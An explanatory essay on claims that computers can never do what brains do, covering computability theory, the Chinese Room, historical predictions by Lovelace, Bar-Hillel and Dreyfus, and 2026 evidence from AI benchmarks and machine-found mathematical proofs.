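# Claims that computers can never do what brains do, and what would prove them

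## What the claim "computers can never do this" says

An impossibility claim about computers is the claim that no computer could ever perform some task that human brains perform. People have made such claims since the 1840s, when Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, could originate nothing. Later writers have named other tasks, including holding a conversation, learning a language and seeing that a mathematical statement is true. These claims are much stronger than forecasts because they cover every program that anyone could ever write. A forecast that computers will not write a good novel within twenty years, for example, can be right even if a computer writes one in the twenty-first year.

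A claim that computers can never do something can be true. Since 1936, mathematicians have proved that no computer program can do certain well-defined tasks. The dispute is over whether anything a brain does is one of these tasks, and it depends on a mathematical model of a computer that is much simpler than the machines people use.

### Algorithms, Turing machines and the Church-Turing thesis

An algorithm is a procedure that a person could carry out by rote, such as long division. Logicians call this an "effective method", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) lists four conditions for one. The method has a finite number of exact instructions, it produces its result in finitely many steps, a person could carry it out with only paper and pencil, and doing so requires no insight or ingenuity.

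In 1936 the English mathematician Alan Turing replaced this informal idea with an exact one, now known as the Turing machine. It has an endless tape divided into squares, a head that scans one square at a time, and a fixed, finite table of rules. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states, and its state and the symbol under the head determine what the head writes, which way it moves, and which state comes next.

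A small example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* adds two whole numbers. The number n appears on the tape as a row of n + 1 ones, so that 3 is 1111 and 4 is 11111, with a single 0 between them. The head starts on the leftmost 1, in state 1, and obeys these rules:

| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (does not arise) | write 0, move right, go to state 2 |
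| 2 | write 1, move right, go to state 3 | keep the 1, move right, stay in state 2 |
| 3 | keep the 0, move right, go to state 4 | keep the 1, move left, stay in state 3 |
| 4 | (does not arise) | write 0, move right, stop |

To add 3 and 4, the machine erases the first 1, moves right to the gap and fills it with a 1. The tape now holds an unbroken row of nine ones. The head then returns to the left end, erases another 1 and stops, leaving eight ones, which is how the tape represents 7. A clerk could follow the table correctly without knowing that it adds numbers.

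A task is computable if some Turing machine gives the right output for every input, however long it takes and however much tape it uses. Some computable tasks would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. The definition leaves out practical limits so that negative results are stronger. If a task is not computable, faster hardware will not help. The standard example of a task that is not computable is the halting problem, which is to tell, for any program, whether it will ever stop.

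Turing also described a universal machine, which reads a description of any other Turing machine from its tape and does what that machine would do. An ordinary digital computer is a universal machine except that its memory is limited, so a claim about all possible computers can be stated as a claim about all possible programs.

According to the Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person could calculate by following rules mechanically. The American logician Alonzo Church independently reached an equivalent position in 1936, from a definition that looked nothing like Turing's. Much of the evidence for the thesis is that these two definitions and several others pick out exactly the same functions. Proving the thesis would require establishing with mathematical certainty that Turing correctly described what people do when they calculate, and according to the Stanford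 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no one has done that.

In Turing's day a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living, and the Church-Turing thesis is about such people. Writers often draw broader conclusions from it. Some conclude that a Turing machine must be able to imitate the brain, since the brain is a mechanism, and others that no machine of any sort could do what a Turing machine cannot. Church's and Turing's arguments support neither conclusion. Whether a Turing machine could simulate everything that goes on in a brain depends on a different and stronger conjecture about physics, the physical Church-Turing thesis.

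### The logical form of the claim

For a given task T, the impossibility claim has two halves:

*Brains perform T, and for every program p, p fails at T.*

The second half is a statement about every program. A single program that performs T would refute it, but no number of failed programs can prove it, because infinitely many would remain untried. Repeated failure by able people is a reason to think a task is hard, and it may reasonably lower confidence that success will come soon. A proof has to rule out even programs that nobody has written, so it must reason from something that all programs have in common. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, concludes that only a logical or mathematical argument could show that some part of cognition is non-computable, and that no such argument is as generally accepted as the proof that the halting problem is non-computable.

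In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory of Computation*, Guerzhoy (2026) recounts a case from 2020 that illustrates the difference. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller found that GPT-2, a program that had learned from text to predict the next word, continued the phrase "Three plus five equals" incorrectly. They argued that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and "any pure LM", meaning any language model that learns from text alone. Nobody doubted that computers can add. The claim was about all language models of this kind, and the evidence for it was the failure of one. GPT-3, a larger model of the same kind, appeared the same year and could do such sums.

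A claimant can maintain an impossibility claim after a refutation by changing the task, T. If the claim is only that there is *some* task computers can never do, a program that performs one task doesn't refute it, because the claimant can move on to another. Refuting it would take a program for every task that brains perform. So it matters a great deal whether the claimant has named the task in advance.

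The first half of the claim, that brains can do the task, is easy to overlook but also needs support. Aaronson (2011) points out in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that the problems computer scientists regard as hopelessly hard, such as splitting an enormous number into its prime factors, are generally at least as hard for people. If brains cannot solve a problem either, a proof that computers cannot solve it would not show a difference between the two.

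### Five senses of "cannot"

"Fails at T" can mean several things. Guerzhoy classifies arguments against autoregressive language models, which produce text one piece at a time and feed each piece back in as input. The categories are based on the kind of limit each argument invokes: the task is uncomputable, intractable, unlearnable, beyond the capacity of one kind of model, or not a computational matter. Several of these limits apply far beyond language models.

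If a task is **uncomputable**, no program can perform it, however much time and memory it has. The physicist Roger Penrose has used Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, to argue that human mathematical insight is uncomputable. Guerzhoy places Lovelace's claim in this category too, because of her remark that the Analytical Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". That reading takes "originate" to refer to what the machine could output, but she may have meant that the programmer would deserve the credit for any output, which is not a limit on what the machine could produce.

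A task is **intractable** if programs can perform it in principle but need time or memory that grows too fast, typically exponentially. When the work grows as the square of a problem's size, doubling the size quadruples the work, but when it grows exponentially, as 2 to the power of the size, each added item doubles the work. Aaronson compares the gap between these growth rates to the gap between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. Rapaport gives the example of perfect chess, for which an algorithm exists, but writing out all the lines of play would take more space and time than the universe contains. Computers still play superb chess because they solve a slightly different problem, finding a move that is good enough.

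The same point applies to an argument the philosopher Jerry Fodor made in 2000. He argued that human-level thought requires solving the frame problem, which means working out which beliefs to revise after something changes. The general form of that problem is intractable. But people do not solve it perfectly either, and a proof that a perfect solution is infeasible would not rule out the approximate one that brains use.

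A task is **unlearnable** if no learning program could find a fast program for it from a feasible amount of data, even though one may exist. In 2024, Iris van Rooij and colleagues offered a proof that human-level AI is unlearnable in this sense, but Guerzhoy disputes it. Informal arguments are often about learnability too. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in 2022 that machines need internal models of how the world works, which could be read as a claim that language models cannot contain them. Guerzhoy thinks the real question is whether language models can learn them from text, since large enough neural networks can represent a very wide range of mechanisms. The mathematician Gil Kalai similarly suggested to Aaronson that an efficient program that passes for human might exist, but that finding it might take exponential resources.

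Some limits concern the capacity of one kind of model. An n-gram model predicts the next word by counting which words have followed the last few, and with any fixed window it cannot add two numbers of arbitrary length. This limit doesn't apply to other kinds of program. Guerzhoy reads sceptics who call language models "stochastic parrots" as saying that these models are like n-gram models and share their limits.

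Two papers count against the comparison. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) objects to the step from "trained on strings" to "can only represent strings". People learn language from sounds, and nobody concludes that they can represent only patterns of sound. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) proves that a language model can simulate a universal Turing machine when its output is repeatedly fed back in as input, even with random internal settings and no training. For a system run this way with no limit on output length, "beyond the model's capacity" means "uncomputable". The theorem does not imply that a plain request in English will make the model do the right computation. It does shift the argument from what such models could represent to what training gives them, which fits Guerzhoy's finding that surprisingly many sceptical arguments turn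 out to be about learnability.

In the last sense, the claim means that the task is not a computational process at all, so it makes no sense to speak of a computer performing it (a **category error**). Bender and Koller made a claim of this sort in the same paper as their prediction about arithmetic, writing that training on the form of language alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning".

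For uncomputability and intractability, Guerzhoy also separates claims that something *is* so from claims that it *may be* so. "Human-level language is uncomputable" is a mathematical assertion and requires a proof, while "human-level language may be uncomputable" is a conjecture or an intuition and requires only a plausible reason. Penrose's argument, taken at face value, is of the first kind. Guerzhoy counts Fodor's as the second, because Fodor did not claim that people always solve the exact frame problem. Reasons that would support "may be" are not enough to conclude "never". The distinction also applies to arguments that AI will succeed. Rapaport argues that it will, but claims only that there is no known logical or mathematical reason why it should not, which does not prove that it will.

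### Performing a task and understanding it

Unlike the other four, category-error claims raise the question of whether doing everything a person does would be enough to make a computer understand anything or be conscious of it. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) gives the best-known argument that it would not, the Chinese Room.

Searle's immediate target was a set of programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale, which answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. A reader asked whether the man ate the hamburger would say no, although the answer isn't stated in the story, and Schank's programs could give answers of that kind. Some researchers held that a program which did this literally understood the story. Searle called their view "strong AI". He had no objection to what he called "weak AI",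 the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

He then imagined himself in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a book of rules in English for matching some symbols with others by their shapes alone. People outside pass in more symbols. He looks them up and passes back whatever the rules prescribe. Unknown to him, the symbols coming in are questions, and those going out are answers so good that no one could tell them from a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, and he does not understand a word of Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* puts the reasoning in three steps:

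1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system running it comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The main reply to Searle, called the systems reply, is that the whole system of man, rule book, notes and stored symbols understands Chinese. The man is only a part of it, comparable to a computer's processor. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system and still not know which symbol means "hamburger".

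Critics such as Ned Block and David Cole deny that the man who memorises the program would be the whole system. They say memorising it would be more like housing a second person in the same skull, one who understands Chinese but no English, so the first person's ignorance is no evidence about the second. Searle replied that the only evidence for this second understander is the good answers, and whether good answers are sufficient for understanding is the point in dispute. That is a fair complaint, but it gives no positive reason to think the second understander is absent. Searle's second premise is secure if it is about the man, but his conclusion needs it to cover everything the man's activity might bring about. Testing the room's answers could not settle the dispute, since both sides accept that the answers are perfect.

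For the impossibility claim, that shared assumption matters more than who wins the argument. Searle's conclusion doesn't rule out any performance by a computer. His story assumes that a program could answer as well as a native speaker, and it would have no point if no program could. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he wrote that a digital computer can "obviously" simulate the operations of the brain. (He cited Church's thesis as the reason, which is one of the stretched uses of the thesis.) He also wrote that brains are machines and that an artefact with the same causal powers as a brain could think, but he denied that running a program could ever be enough by itself. A computer that ran a company or won a literary prize would not be a counterexample to his argument, which gives no reason to expect computers to fail at either.

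Writers on this subject often conflate the two issues, which Aaronson calls "metaphysical" and "practical". The metaphysical issue is whether a program that passed every test would really have a mind, and the practical issue is whether anyone could write such a program. Aaronson observes that people arguing against AI often assert that machine minds are metaphysically impossible, then support this with a list of things that computers will never do, such as composing symphonies or falling in love. People who argue this way often don't consider what they would say if a program did all of them, or they respond with a longer list. A 2023 *New York Times* essay by Noam Chomsky and two co-authors can be read as addressing either issue. They wrote that ChatGPT and similar programs are "constitutionally unable to balance creativity with constraint", and so lack moral thinking. This could be a prediction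 that such programs will never produce the answers a morally serious person would give, which observation could refute. It could also mean that no answers, however good, would count as moral thinking, in which case observation has no bearing on it. Guerzhoy thinks the second reading is more charitable, because it doesn't attribute an unproven mathematical claim to Chomsky and his co-authors.

When the task is conversation, the practical claim has to refer to limits on resources such as time or memory. Turing proposed in 1950 that a program should count as intelligent if a judge exchanging typed messages with it could not reliably tell it from a person. Any such exchange is finite, and Aaronson allows a generous 10<sup>20</sup> bits. In principle, a table could list every possible conversation up to that length, along with what a given person would say next. The table would not fit in the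 observable universe and nobody could fill it in, but a Turing machine can look things up in any finite table, so the task is computable. Aaronson concludes that the claim that no program could pass the test is false if it sets no limit on time or memory. An opponent of AI can accept that a program could pass but deny that it would have a mind, as Searle did. An opponent can also conjecture that running or finding such a program would take astronomical resources, though Aaronson saw little prospect in 2011 that anyone would soon prove this.

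## What people said computers could never do, and what happened

Several people claimed in print that computers would never perform a particular task, so readers can compare their exact words with later events. Retellings tend to make these claims more sweeping. Some writers did mean every possible machine, but others meant only the machines or methods of their own day, and a few switched from one meaning to the other within a page.

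### Lovelace's engine and Turing's list

Lovelace wrote her remark about the Analytical Engine in 1843, in the last of the notes she added to her translation of an article on the machine. She went on to write that the engine could follow mathematical analysis but had "no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths", in the text reproduced by Classics in the History of Psychology. She said she wanted to head off exaggerated ideas about this one machine, which Babbage never finished. She did not write that no machine could ever originate anything. She thought only a working engine could settle, to everyone's satisfaction, whether it could follow analysis in full.

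In an earlier note she even proposed using the engine for calculations that brains find "difficult or impossible to work out unerringly", such as those for the Moon's motion. Astronomers had published several sets of values for the roughly 295 coefficients describing this motion. They disagreed about whether 14 of these were positive or negative, and agreed exactly on only 101 of the rest.

Later readers of Lovelace made the broader claim that machines can never do anything new. Turing (1950) answered it. He thought Lovelace had simply lacked evidence that machines could be original. He added that the Analytical Engine was a universal machine, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any digital machine that was original. To people who said a machine could never surprise them, he replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had been careless in working out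 what they would do.

Turing also collected things that people told him a machine would never do, including being kind, having a sense of humour, learning from experience, using words properly, falling in love and enjoying strawberries and cream. He observed that people usually offered no support for these claims, and suggested that they were generalizing from the thousands of machines they had seen, nearly all of them ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for any other. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He thought many of the limits people had noticed came from small storage, since until recently a capacity of even a thousand digits had been very rare.

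Learning from experience was among the first things computers did from Turing's list of what people said machines could never do. By 1965, a draughts program by Arthur Samuel, which included a learning component, had beaten a former Connecticut champion. Language models now use words properly by any ordinary standard, which was also on the list. So was enjoying strawberries, but no performance could show that a machine enjoyed them. Turing suspected that many items on the list were really claims about consciousness.

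### Bar-Hillel on translation

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and early machine translation researcher, asked in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960) how a computer could translate "The box was in the pen" in a story about a boy looking for his toy box. "Pen" can mean a writing instrument or an enclosure for small children. He claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to choose the second meaning, which any competent reader chooses at once.

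Bar-Hillel's reason was that choosing the right meaning of "pen" depends on knowledge about the world. Readers know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and fountain pens are, but no dictionary contained that information. The mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested in 1949 that a program could determine the meaning of any word from enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers, who also use what they already know.

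Colleagues asked Bar-Hillel why nobody could give the machine the knowledge too. He answered that this would take a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". He argued that the number of facts a person knows is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room holds eight chairs also knows that it holds more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. People infer such facts when they need them. Bar-Hillel granted that a machine making the same inferences was conceivable, but wrote that no one had yet made a serious proposal for getting it to make them when a person would.

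That last point supports "not yet". Elsewhere in the same text he claimed no more than that when he called fully automatic high-quality translation a dream that would not come true "in the foreseeable future". The longer survey to which he attached the argument, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, has a section on partly mechanised translation, which he expected to be commercially attainable soon. But he also wrote that a few per cent of the work would stay "beyond the reach of every conceivable effort". Time's report *Translation Trouble* says he gave up all hope of acceptable literary translation by machine, because the job needs abilities that "cannot be built into a machine". Those words are the magazine's summary, so they are poor evidence of what he claimed.

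The modest version of Bar-Hillel's claim, that good machine translation was not coming soon, came true. In 1966 an advisory committee in the United States found no machine translation of general scientific text and none in immediate prospect, and the government cancelled its funding for the field. The strong version, that no imaginable program could work out that "pen" meant a playpen, is false, since ordinary language models now do this. Bar-Hillel was right that the task requires knowledge of the world, but in 1960 he assumed that people would have to write that knowledge down for the machine. Programs instead picked up much of it from text while learning to predict words.

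### Dreyfus on chess, language and skill

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the most influential early critic of AI. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, he argued that people process information in ways that digital computers cannot. In one of these, which he called fringe consciousness, people are influenced by facts they aren't attending to. He quoted a chess player who *noticed* that an opponent's rook was undefended, without checking every piece in turn, and only then began to work through possible moves. Dreyfus thought that programs could do only the second part, "counting out" the alternatives, and in chess the number of alternatives grows exponentially.

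He also argued that people can tell what is essential in a problem from what is incidental, and that they tolerate ambiguity, making a word only as precise as the situation demands. Betting on horses shows why he thought this mattered. A horse's age, jockey and past form are usually enough to go on, but occasionally the result depends on whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod or the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A machine could never finish examining every possibly relevant fact, but if it ignored most of them, it would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person.

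Dreyfus then sorted intelligent activities by how well digital computers could perform them. He accepted that they could handle rote association and simple formal tasks such as noughts and crosses. He judged chess, go and other complex formal tasks "amenable to only a small extent", and everyday activities without fixed rules, above all the use of natural language, "totally intractable".

Dreyfus limited even this claim to certain kinds of machine. He wrote that major progress in the two harder areas would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", for which the only existing prototype was the brain. On chess he was inconsistent. He conceded that for a finite game the objection was only practical, because a machine could in principle calculate every line of play. A few pages later he argued that any attempt to refine a program's definition of a term like "danger" would end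 in a loop, so the limits of such programs were "a matter of principle rather than simply of practice". Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, thinks that by "digital computer" Dreyfus often meant one programmed with the methods of the 1960s.

On that reading, much of the paper holds up, but its verdict on chess does not. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by counting out alternatives very quickly. Go fits Dreyfus's argument better. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the leading professional Lee Sedol in 2016, combined search with neural networks that had learned which moves looked promising, an ability close to the one he had said was missing. But AlphaGo still ran on digital computers, as do the language models that handle the task he called totally intractable.

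Dreyfus expanded the paper into a book, *What Computers Can't Do*, in 1972. Several claims about physical skill are now attributed to him. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in a reply called *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that Dreyfus had argued in 1967 that no one could reasonably expect a computer-controlled arm to move fast enough to play ping-pong. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported a robot arm that played table tennis at the level of a decent amateur. Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, writes that Dreyfus claimed computers could never drive cars, because driving relies on skills that nobody can spell out as instructions. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers. Both claims fit Dreyfus's general argument, but the wording is Papert's and Lowney's, and Papert was writing as an opponent, so neither should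 count as a failed prediction in Dreyfus's own words.

### Turning arguments into predictions

Dreyfus's record depends heavily on which prediction one takes from his paper. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) proposed a way to make that choice openly. They counted any statement about future AI as a prediction if observation could show it to be false. When a philosopher's conclusion was not testable, they looked for the intuition behind it and asked what that intuition would lead one to expect. For example, the philosopher John Lucas argued that Gödel's theorem rules out AI, and they drew from his argument the weaker prediction that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AI systems.

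They recognised that an author might reject the prediction drawn from his work. They also warned against picking a foolish version of an opponent's argument or a safe version of one's own, and recommended looking for the most reasonable version that could turn out false. This often shows that an argument rules out less than it seems to. Bruce Edmonds, for instance, had shown that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. His result still allows for a program that outperforms every human in every situation that any human will ever encounter.

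Armstrong and his co-authors compared Dreyfus's predictions with those in the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI research got its name. Bender (2026) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence* that the organisers began from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. She objects that calling this a conjecture let them argue from it without defending it. The organisers included leading experts, while Dreyfus was a philosopher with no background in computing. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the Dartmouth predictions should have been more reliable by every reasonable measure, but that Dreyfus's turned out to be more reliable.

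They called Dreyfus's work very prescient. He had noticed that early successes led to grand claims and then to unexpected difficulties, and he correctly expected the optimism of 1965 to go the same way. He had also identified the causes of the trouble, including ambiguity, context and the parts of thinking that people are not aware of. But they thought he had pushed his conclusions to extremes and had not foreseen that researchers would find new methods.

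This seems a fair assessment of Dreyfus as a forecaster over ten or twenty years. It does not support the impossibility claim, because everything he got right was about the methods in use at the time. His prediction that programs that search through explicit rules would stall on language was excellent, but he used much the same evidence to predict, wrongly, that digital computers could not handle language.

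### Three claims since 2013

In 2013 the neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis, known for connecting brains to machines, dismissed the idea that computers would soon overtake people. Genetic Literacy Project's *The brain is not computable* quotes him: "The brain is not computable and no engineering can reproduce it." He seems to have meant this without qualification. In The Mind of the Universe's interview *Miguel Nicolelis*, he said that the brain computes with its organic tissue, in a way "not reducible to an algorithm". In 2015 his laboratory announced a book he had written with a mathematician, arguing that no Turing machine can simulate the brain.

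Nothing computers have done since then refutes Nicolelis, because his claim was about the brain and he didn't name a task that computers could never do. Even if a computer matched people at everything, he could still hold that it worked differently. One reason he gave in the interview is that evolution produced the brain through millions of random steps, which no laboratory or machine could simulate. But simulating a brain would not require repeating its evolution, just as mapping a coastline does not require repeating the erosion that shaped it.

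Chomsky and his co-authors made a narrower claim in a 2023 *New York Times* essay. They denied that ChatGPT, and programs that learn from data the way it does, could balance creativity with constraint, but they allowed that machines might one day surpass human minds by other means. They included one example that anyone could check. Such programs, they wrote, might well take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John will not talk to people, when it means that there is no point in talking to him. Language models now explain the sentence correctly. This does not strictly refute the claim, because they had written only that programs might get the sentence wrong, but it removes their clearest evidence that the supposed defect affects what the programs do.

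The computer scientist Peter Denning revived the argument about skill in July 2026 with *Turing's Mistake*. The publisher, CRC Press, says in its description of the book that tacit knowledge is essential for human intelligence and "can never be known by machines". Tacit knowledge is what people know but cannot put into words. The publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, lists five kinds: common sense, everyday dealings with other people and the environment, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and social and historical culture.

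Denning argues that a computer can use only what someone has encoded in a physical form it can recognise, and that tacit knowledge is hard to encode. He points to Cyc, a project begun in the 1980s to write down common sense as a list of facts. After forty years, Cyc had 25 million entries and still fell short of what an expert knows. He adds that a virtuoso violinist cannot tell a pupil how to produce beautiful music.

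Denning writes that "we do not know how to encode" the knowledge behind skilled performance, and that how people hold it "is largely a mystery". Neither statement implies that encoding it is impossible. He also treats writing knowledge down as rules and storing it in a network as the same kind of encoding. Nobody can write down as rules what AlphaGo's networks learned about go, but the networks store it as numbers, and the programmers did not have to articulate it first. Denning accepts that neural networks will develop tacit knowledge of their own, which people will not understand, so he needs to explain why human know-how could never take that form. Saying that an "uncrossable divide" separates people from machines assumes this conclusion without giving a reason for it.

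Some of Denning's claims can be tested. He predicts that larger language models will not meet the aim of Turing's test, to be indistinguishable from a human thinker. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges who chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5, told to play a character, took the model for the human 73% of the time. Five minutes is short, and Denning could ask for a harder test. His claim that no robot can grasp how a musician feels, however, is about experience, so a robot's musical performance could not settle it.

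### Forecasts that computers would succeed

People who expected computers to succeed have a poor record as well. Dreyfus and Muehlhauser between them quote many early forecasts, including these:

| Forecaster and year | Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erwin Reifler, 1957 | A device that reads a whole printed page at a glance | about 1959 | Still not in sight in 1963 |
| Herbert Simon, 1957 | A computer as world chess champion | 1967 | Thirty years late |
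| Herbert Simon, 1957 | A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | 1967 | Decades late |
| Herbert Gelernter, 1960 | Machines prove interesting theorems in number theory | 1963 | Did not happen by then |
| Herbert Simon, 1960 | Machines able to do any work a man can do | 1980 | Did not happen by then |
| I. J. Good, 1962 | Machines take over the hardest problems of science | 1978 | Did not happen by then |

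Even Bar-Hillel, who collected other people's failed forecasts, reported in 1959 that a reliable print reader was about five years away by the best estimates he knew of. Dreyfus noted in 1965 that the five years had passed.

Some of these quotations need as much care as the claims about what computers could never do. Simon's line about any work a man can do is often dated 1965, though Muehlhauser dates it to 1960. Simon was discussing which jobs it would pay to automate, and he expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough physical work and face-to-face services. In 1970, *Life* magazine attributed an even bolder forecast to Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would arrive within three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contains so many other errors that the quotation is best dropped.

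Not all researchers were so hopeful. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50 years.

Both kinds of error came from extrapolating from recent results. Simon had watched programs prove theorems in logic and play legal chess, and he expected progress to continue. Dreyfus watched the same chess programs fail to improve for years and concluded that they would not improve. A forum post called *The weakest arguments for and against human level AI* finds equally thin reasoning on both sides in later decades. Optimists inferred human-level AI from the growth of computing power without explaining where the software would come from. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued this way in 1977 that thinking machines might begin to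 appear in ten years. Skeptics asserted that only humans have free will or creativity and then wrote at length about other subjects.

Simon's chess forecast missed its date, but computers did become champions, so he was right that they could. By contrast, a claim that no computer could ever perform a task is proved false when one does, though it may still have been right about the methods of the time.

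### From past failures to the next "never"

The failure of earlier "never" claims is weak evidence that the next one will fail, because the list of them is selective. People remember a claim like Bar-Hillel's because a machine later made it look foolish, and nobody collects dull predictions that came true. Armstrong and colleagues head their discussion of predictions with a Boeing engineer who declared that no one would ever build a bigger plane than the Boeing 247, which held ten people. A quotation chosen because it was so wrong doesn't show how often such predictions fail. Muehlhauser found a similar problem in a collection of 65 dated forecasts of AI, about 70% of which came from the first AI scientists, one close-knit group of futurists and a single series of interviews.

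The record is also biased in a way that careful sampling would not fix. Without a proof, a claim that computers can never do something can be refuted but not confirmed, however long we wait. If a thousand such claims were true and ten were false, a historian would eventually find ten refuted claims and a thousand open ones, and might report that every settled claim was wrong.

Some impossibility claims have held up well. Armstrong and his co-authors give the example of perpetual motion machines, which the law of conservation of energy rules out, and every attempt to build one has failed. The 1936 proof that no program solves the halting problem still stands, and Minsky and Papert's 1969 theorems about simple neural networks still hold for those networks. Each claim was based on reasoning that covers every machine in question, and the evidence for conservation of energy goes beyond failed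 perpetual motion machines.

Bar-Hillel, Dreyfus and Denning each argued that a machine could not have an ability because people could not write down the rules or facts behind it. Programs have since acquired several such abilities by learning, including choosing between word senses and recognising a promising move in go. Any argument that relies on this reasoning therefore deserves less trust than it did in 1960, whatever the task. This history gives no reason to doubt a mathematical proof that computers can't do something, if anyone produces one, and it barely affects Nicolelis's claim about the brain.

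### From "has not" to "cannot"

Computers still fail at some things that people do well, and two studies from November 2026 measured this. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. Epoch graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees, and no model met that standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

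Kelly and colleagues at Google tested simpler abilities in *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of the 18 models they tested answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try. The average for those five fell to 86% when a model had to be right on every repeated try and every close variant of a question. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text.

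These numbers give some support to the claim that computers cannot see or do research, but they can't prove it, because each study describes particular models in one month and the claim covers every program that anyone could write. Turing criticised people for generalising in this way from the machines of 1950. Dreyfus did the same when he took nine years of bad computer chess as a sign that AI research would not reach its goal.

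The details of the results also fit poorly with a fixed barrier. A model that answers a question correctly and then misses a close variant is unreliable rather than wholly incapable. Epoch found a 17-point gap on this kind of work between two models that roughly tie on its benchmark index, so performance on it depends a good deal on how a company builds its model. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre. Kelly and colleagues built their exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so it concentrates on weak spots.

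The vision result is the strongest hint of a limit, because more reasoning did little to fix the errors. Current models may take in too little of an image for later reasoning to recover what they missed. That would be a limit on one kind of model, and a different program with a camera might not share it.

Repeated failure is stronger evidence when many people have tried hard for a long time, using different methods, and results have stopped improving. It is then reasonable to expect the next attempt to fail too, but not to expect every later attempt to fail.

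### Original mathematics and the AI effect

The claim that machines cannot do original mathematics was tested directly in October 2026, when OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI reported the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The result implies two other central conjectures in every dimension, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, which asks how little room one needs to turn a needle around. Human mathematicians had solved the Kakeya problem in three dimensions only in 2025.

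The models found the proof on 18 October, and a version in Lean followed a day later. OpenAI published the two together. Lean is a language in which a program checks every step, so the proof's correctness does not depend on anyone's opinion of the models. In November, AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a far more famous problem.

The claim that computers have "no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths" is therefore false as a statement about all computers. The claim on Turing's list that a machine can never do anything really new is also false, if a proof that experts had failed to find for 35 years counts as new. People did pose the problem and judge it important, but choosing good problems is a separate ability. Epoch's finding about models that reuse ideas and miss the key results is relevant evidence about that ability. One can also object that the credit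 belongs to the people who built the models and to the mathematicians whose work the models learned from. Turing answered this objection in 1950 by asking who could be sure that their own original work had not grown from a seed planted by teachers.

People often stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a computer can do it, a tendency called the "AI effect". Turing described an early form of it. He wrote that people are unimpressed when someone explains how a machine could do a task thought to be beyond machines, because they think the method "really rather base". Commenters on the forum post about weak arguments quote a debater who dismissed working programs as "mere programs, not AI". By that definition AI is impossible, but only because the speaker won't apply the term to any program that exists.

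People can have good reason to change their minds about what a task requires after a computer masters it. Many AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed that whoever understood great chess would understand the core of human intellect. Deep Blue played great chess but could do almost nothing else. People who then decided that chess required less general intelligence than they had supposed were learning from the evidence, and optimists needed to learn this as much as sceptics did. But someone who had said that no machine could play chess well is being evasive if they then reply that chess was never the point.

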